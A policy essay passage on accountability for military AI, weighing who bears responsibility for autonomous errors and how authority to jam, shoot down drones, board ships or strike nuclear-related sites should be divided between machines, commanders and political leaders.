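Some philosophers argue that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap. A person is to blame for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled it. The programmer did not know where the weapon would fight, the commander could not predict what it would do, and it makes no sense to punish the machine. If they are right, people may die wrongfully without anyone being to blame.

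The usual answer is that whoever deploys a system is accountable for it. *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets "appropriate care", which the 2023 Political Declaration promises commanders will exercise, as a conscious decision about a particular use, based on the system's function, the commander's training, the target, the surroundings and the law. A commander can be at fault without being able to predict every output. For example, a commander who uses an air-defence system near a busy airport after tests have shown that it confuses airliners with missiles is already at fault for that choice.

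The reply is weaker when the commander never had a real choice. The Cove describes an Australian commander who has ninety seconds to decide on AI target recommendations that they cannot fully audit but must answer for. Here, as with other approvals that leave no time to check, the officials who set the time limit bear most of the responsibility. The reply is even harder to apply to the Chinese ship, because nobody had deployed the chatbot to decide on boardings. It would help to have a clear rule that a system has only the authority a named official has given it in writing, and that anyone who lets it influence the use of force beyond that must answer for the result.

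Some errors would still be nobody's fault, such as a rare failure in a well-tested system, but the state could owe the victims an explanation and compensation. International Law Blog's *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI strengthens a trend towards judging states by the effects of their acts, because it can be impossible to establish what anyone intended. Judging states this way would close much of the responsibility gap for them, but not for individuals.

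### Matching the decision to the act

None of these claimants should hold authority over every act. Considering whether an act can be reversed and whether another state is likely to see it as crossing a threshold can help divide authority between them. A reversible act may still appear to cross a threshold. During the Cold War, the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic* instructed the commander to warn crewed retaliatory forces that they might be recalled before reaching their targets. Bombers can turn back, unlike missiles, but a rival that sees them take off may already believe that war has begun.

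Both questions are ways of estimating the cost of a mistake. Suppose a machine is wrong 5 per cent of the time and a person 1 per cent, but asking the person causes a delay that costs D. If a mistake costs L, the machine should act alone when

0.05 × L < 0.01 × L + D

or when L is less than 25 times D. If the delay costs 1 and a mistake costs 5, the machine should act. If a mistake costs 1,000, a person should decide. A missile approaching a ship might raise the cost of delay to 100, which would justify an automatic response as long as a mistake cost less than 2,500. But if the target might be an airliner, a mistake could cost far more than that.

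A machine should not estimate the probability of escalation on its own, because there have been too few comparable crises for it to learn where another state's thresholds lie. Renic (2026), in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, doubts that AI can supply the judgement this estimate requires, and discusses a principle that even limited force should carry a presumption against escalation.

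A machine could jam a drone without human approval, within limits on power, area and time that a commander had set, because an operator can switch off the jammer and few governments would treat brief interference with one drone as a serious attack. The limits matter because a jammed drone can crash, and strong jamming can disrupt the navigation of passing airliners. Jamming that might affect a nuclear power's warning or command systems needs a political decision.

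Shooting down a drone can't be reversed, and in 2019 the loss of one surveillance drone brought the United States close to bombing Iran. A commander on the spot should normally decide whether to fire. A machine could fire without approval if the drone was about to hit people and the airspace was closed to civilian traffic, since a misidentified target there would be unlikely to be an airliner. The commander should need permission from higher command to fire over international waters or a disputed border, unless the force is under attack.

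A navy that boards a foreign ship can withdraw its boarding party, but it can't undo a death or the insult to the country whose flag the ship flies. On the high seas in peacetime, a warship may generally board a foreign merchant vessel without that country's consent only in a few cases, such as suspected piracy. Warring states have wider rights to search neutral ships. Leaders usually have time to decide, because a navy can follow a ship for hours or days. The United States has agreements with Panama and Liberia, two of the largest ship registries, to speed up requests to search vessels suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. Commanders could use such agreements under standing orders. But boarding a Chinese ship without China's consent risks a confrontation with a nuclear power, so political leaders should decide, after someone has checked the claim about its cargo against the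 original source.

Only the head of government should be able to authorise a strike on a nuclear-related site, with enough time and independent information for the approval to be a real check. The damage is irreversible, and if the site supports a nuclear power's forces, the victim may think a nuclear attack has begun. Legislatures could prohibit leaders from delegating this decision to officers or machines. A leader might still choose to strike, as President Trump did in June 2025 when he ordered the bombing of Iranian enrichment sites. Iran answered with a limited missile attack on an American base in Qatar, but it had no nuclear weapons to lose, so its response is a poor guide to what Russia or China would do after losing a warning radar.

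The greater difficulty is knowing which sites are nuclear-related. A targeting program may list a radar or data centre as an ordinary military target because its database does not record that nuclear forces also use the site. Intelligence staff would need to draw up a list of protected sites before a war and block the program from proposing them. Where they were unsure, they would have to treat the site as nuclear-related, even though an enemy could then protect ordinary equipment by placing it next to nuclear forces. They could not refer every doubtful case to the country's leader. Spending ten minutes on each of 100 requests a day would take more than 16 hours, and the leader would soon be approving whatever the staff put forward.
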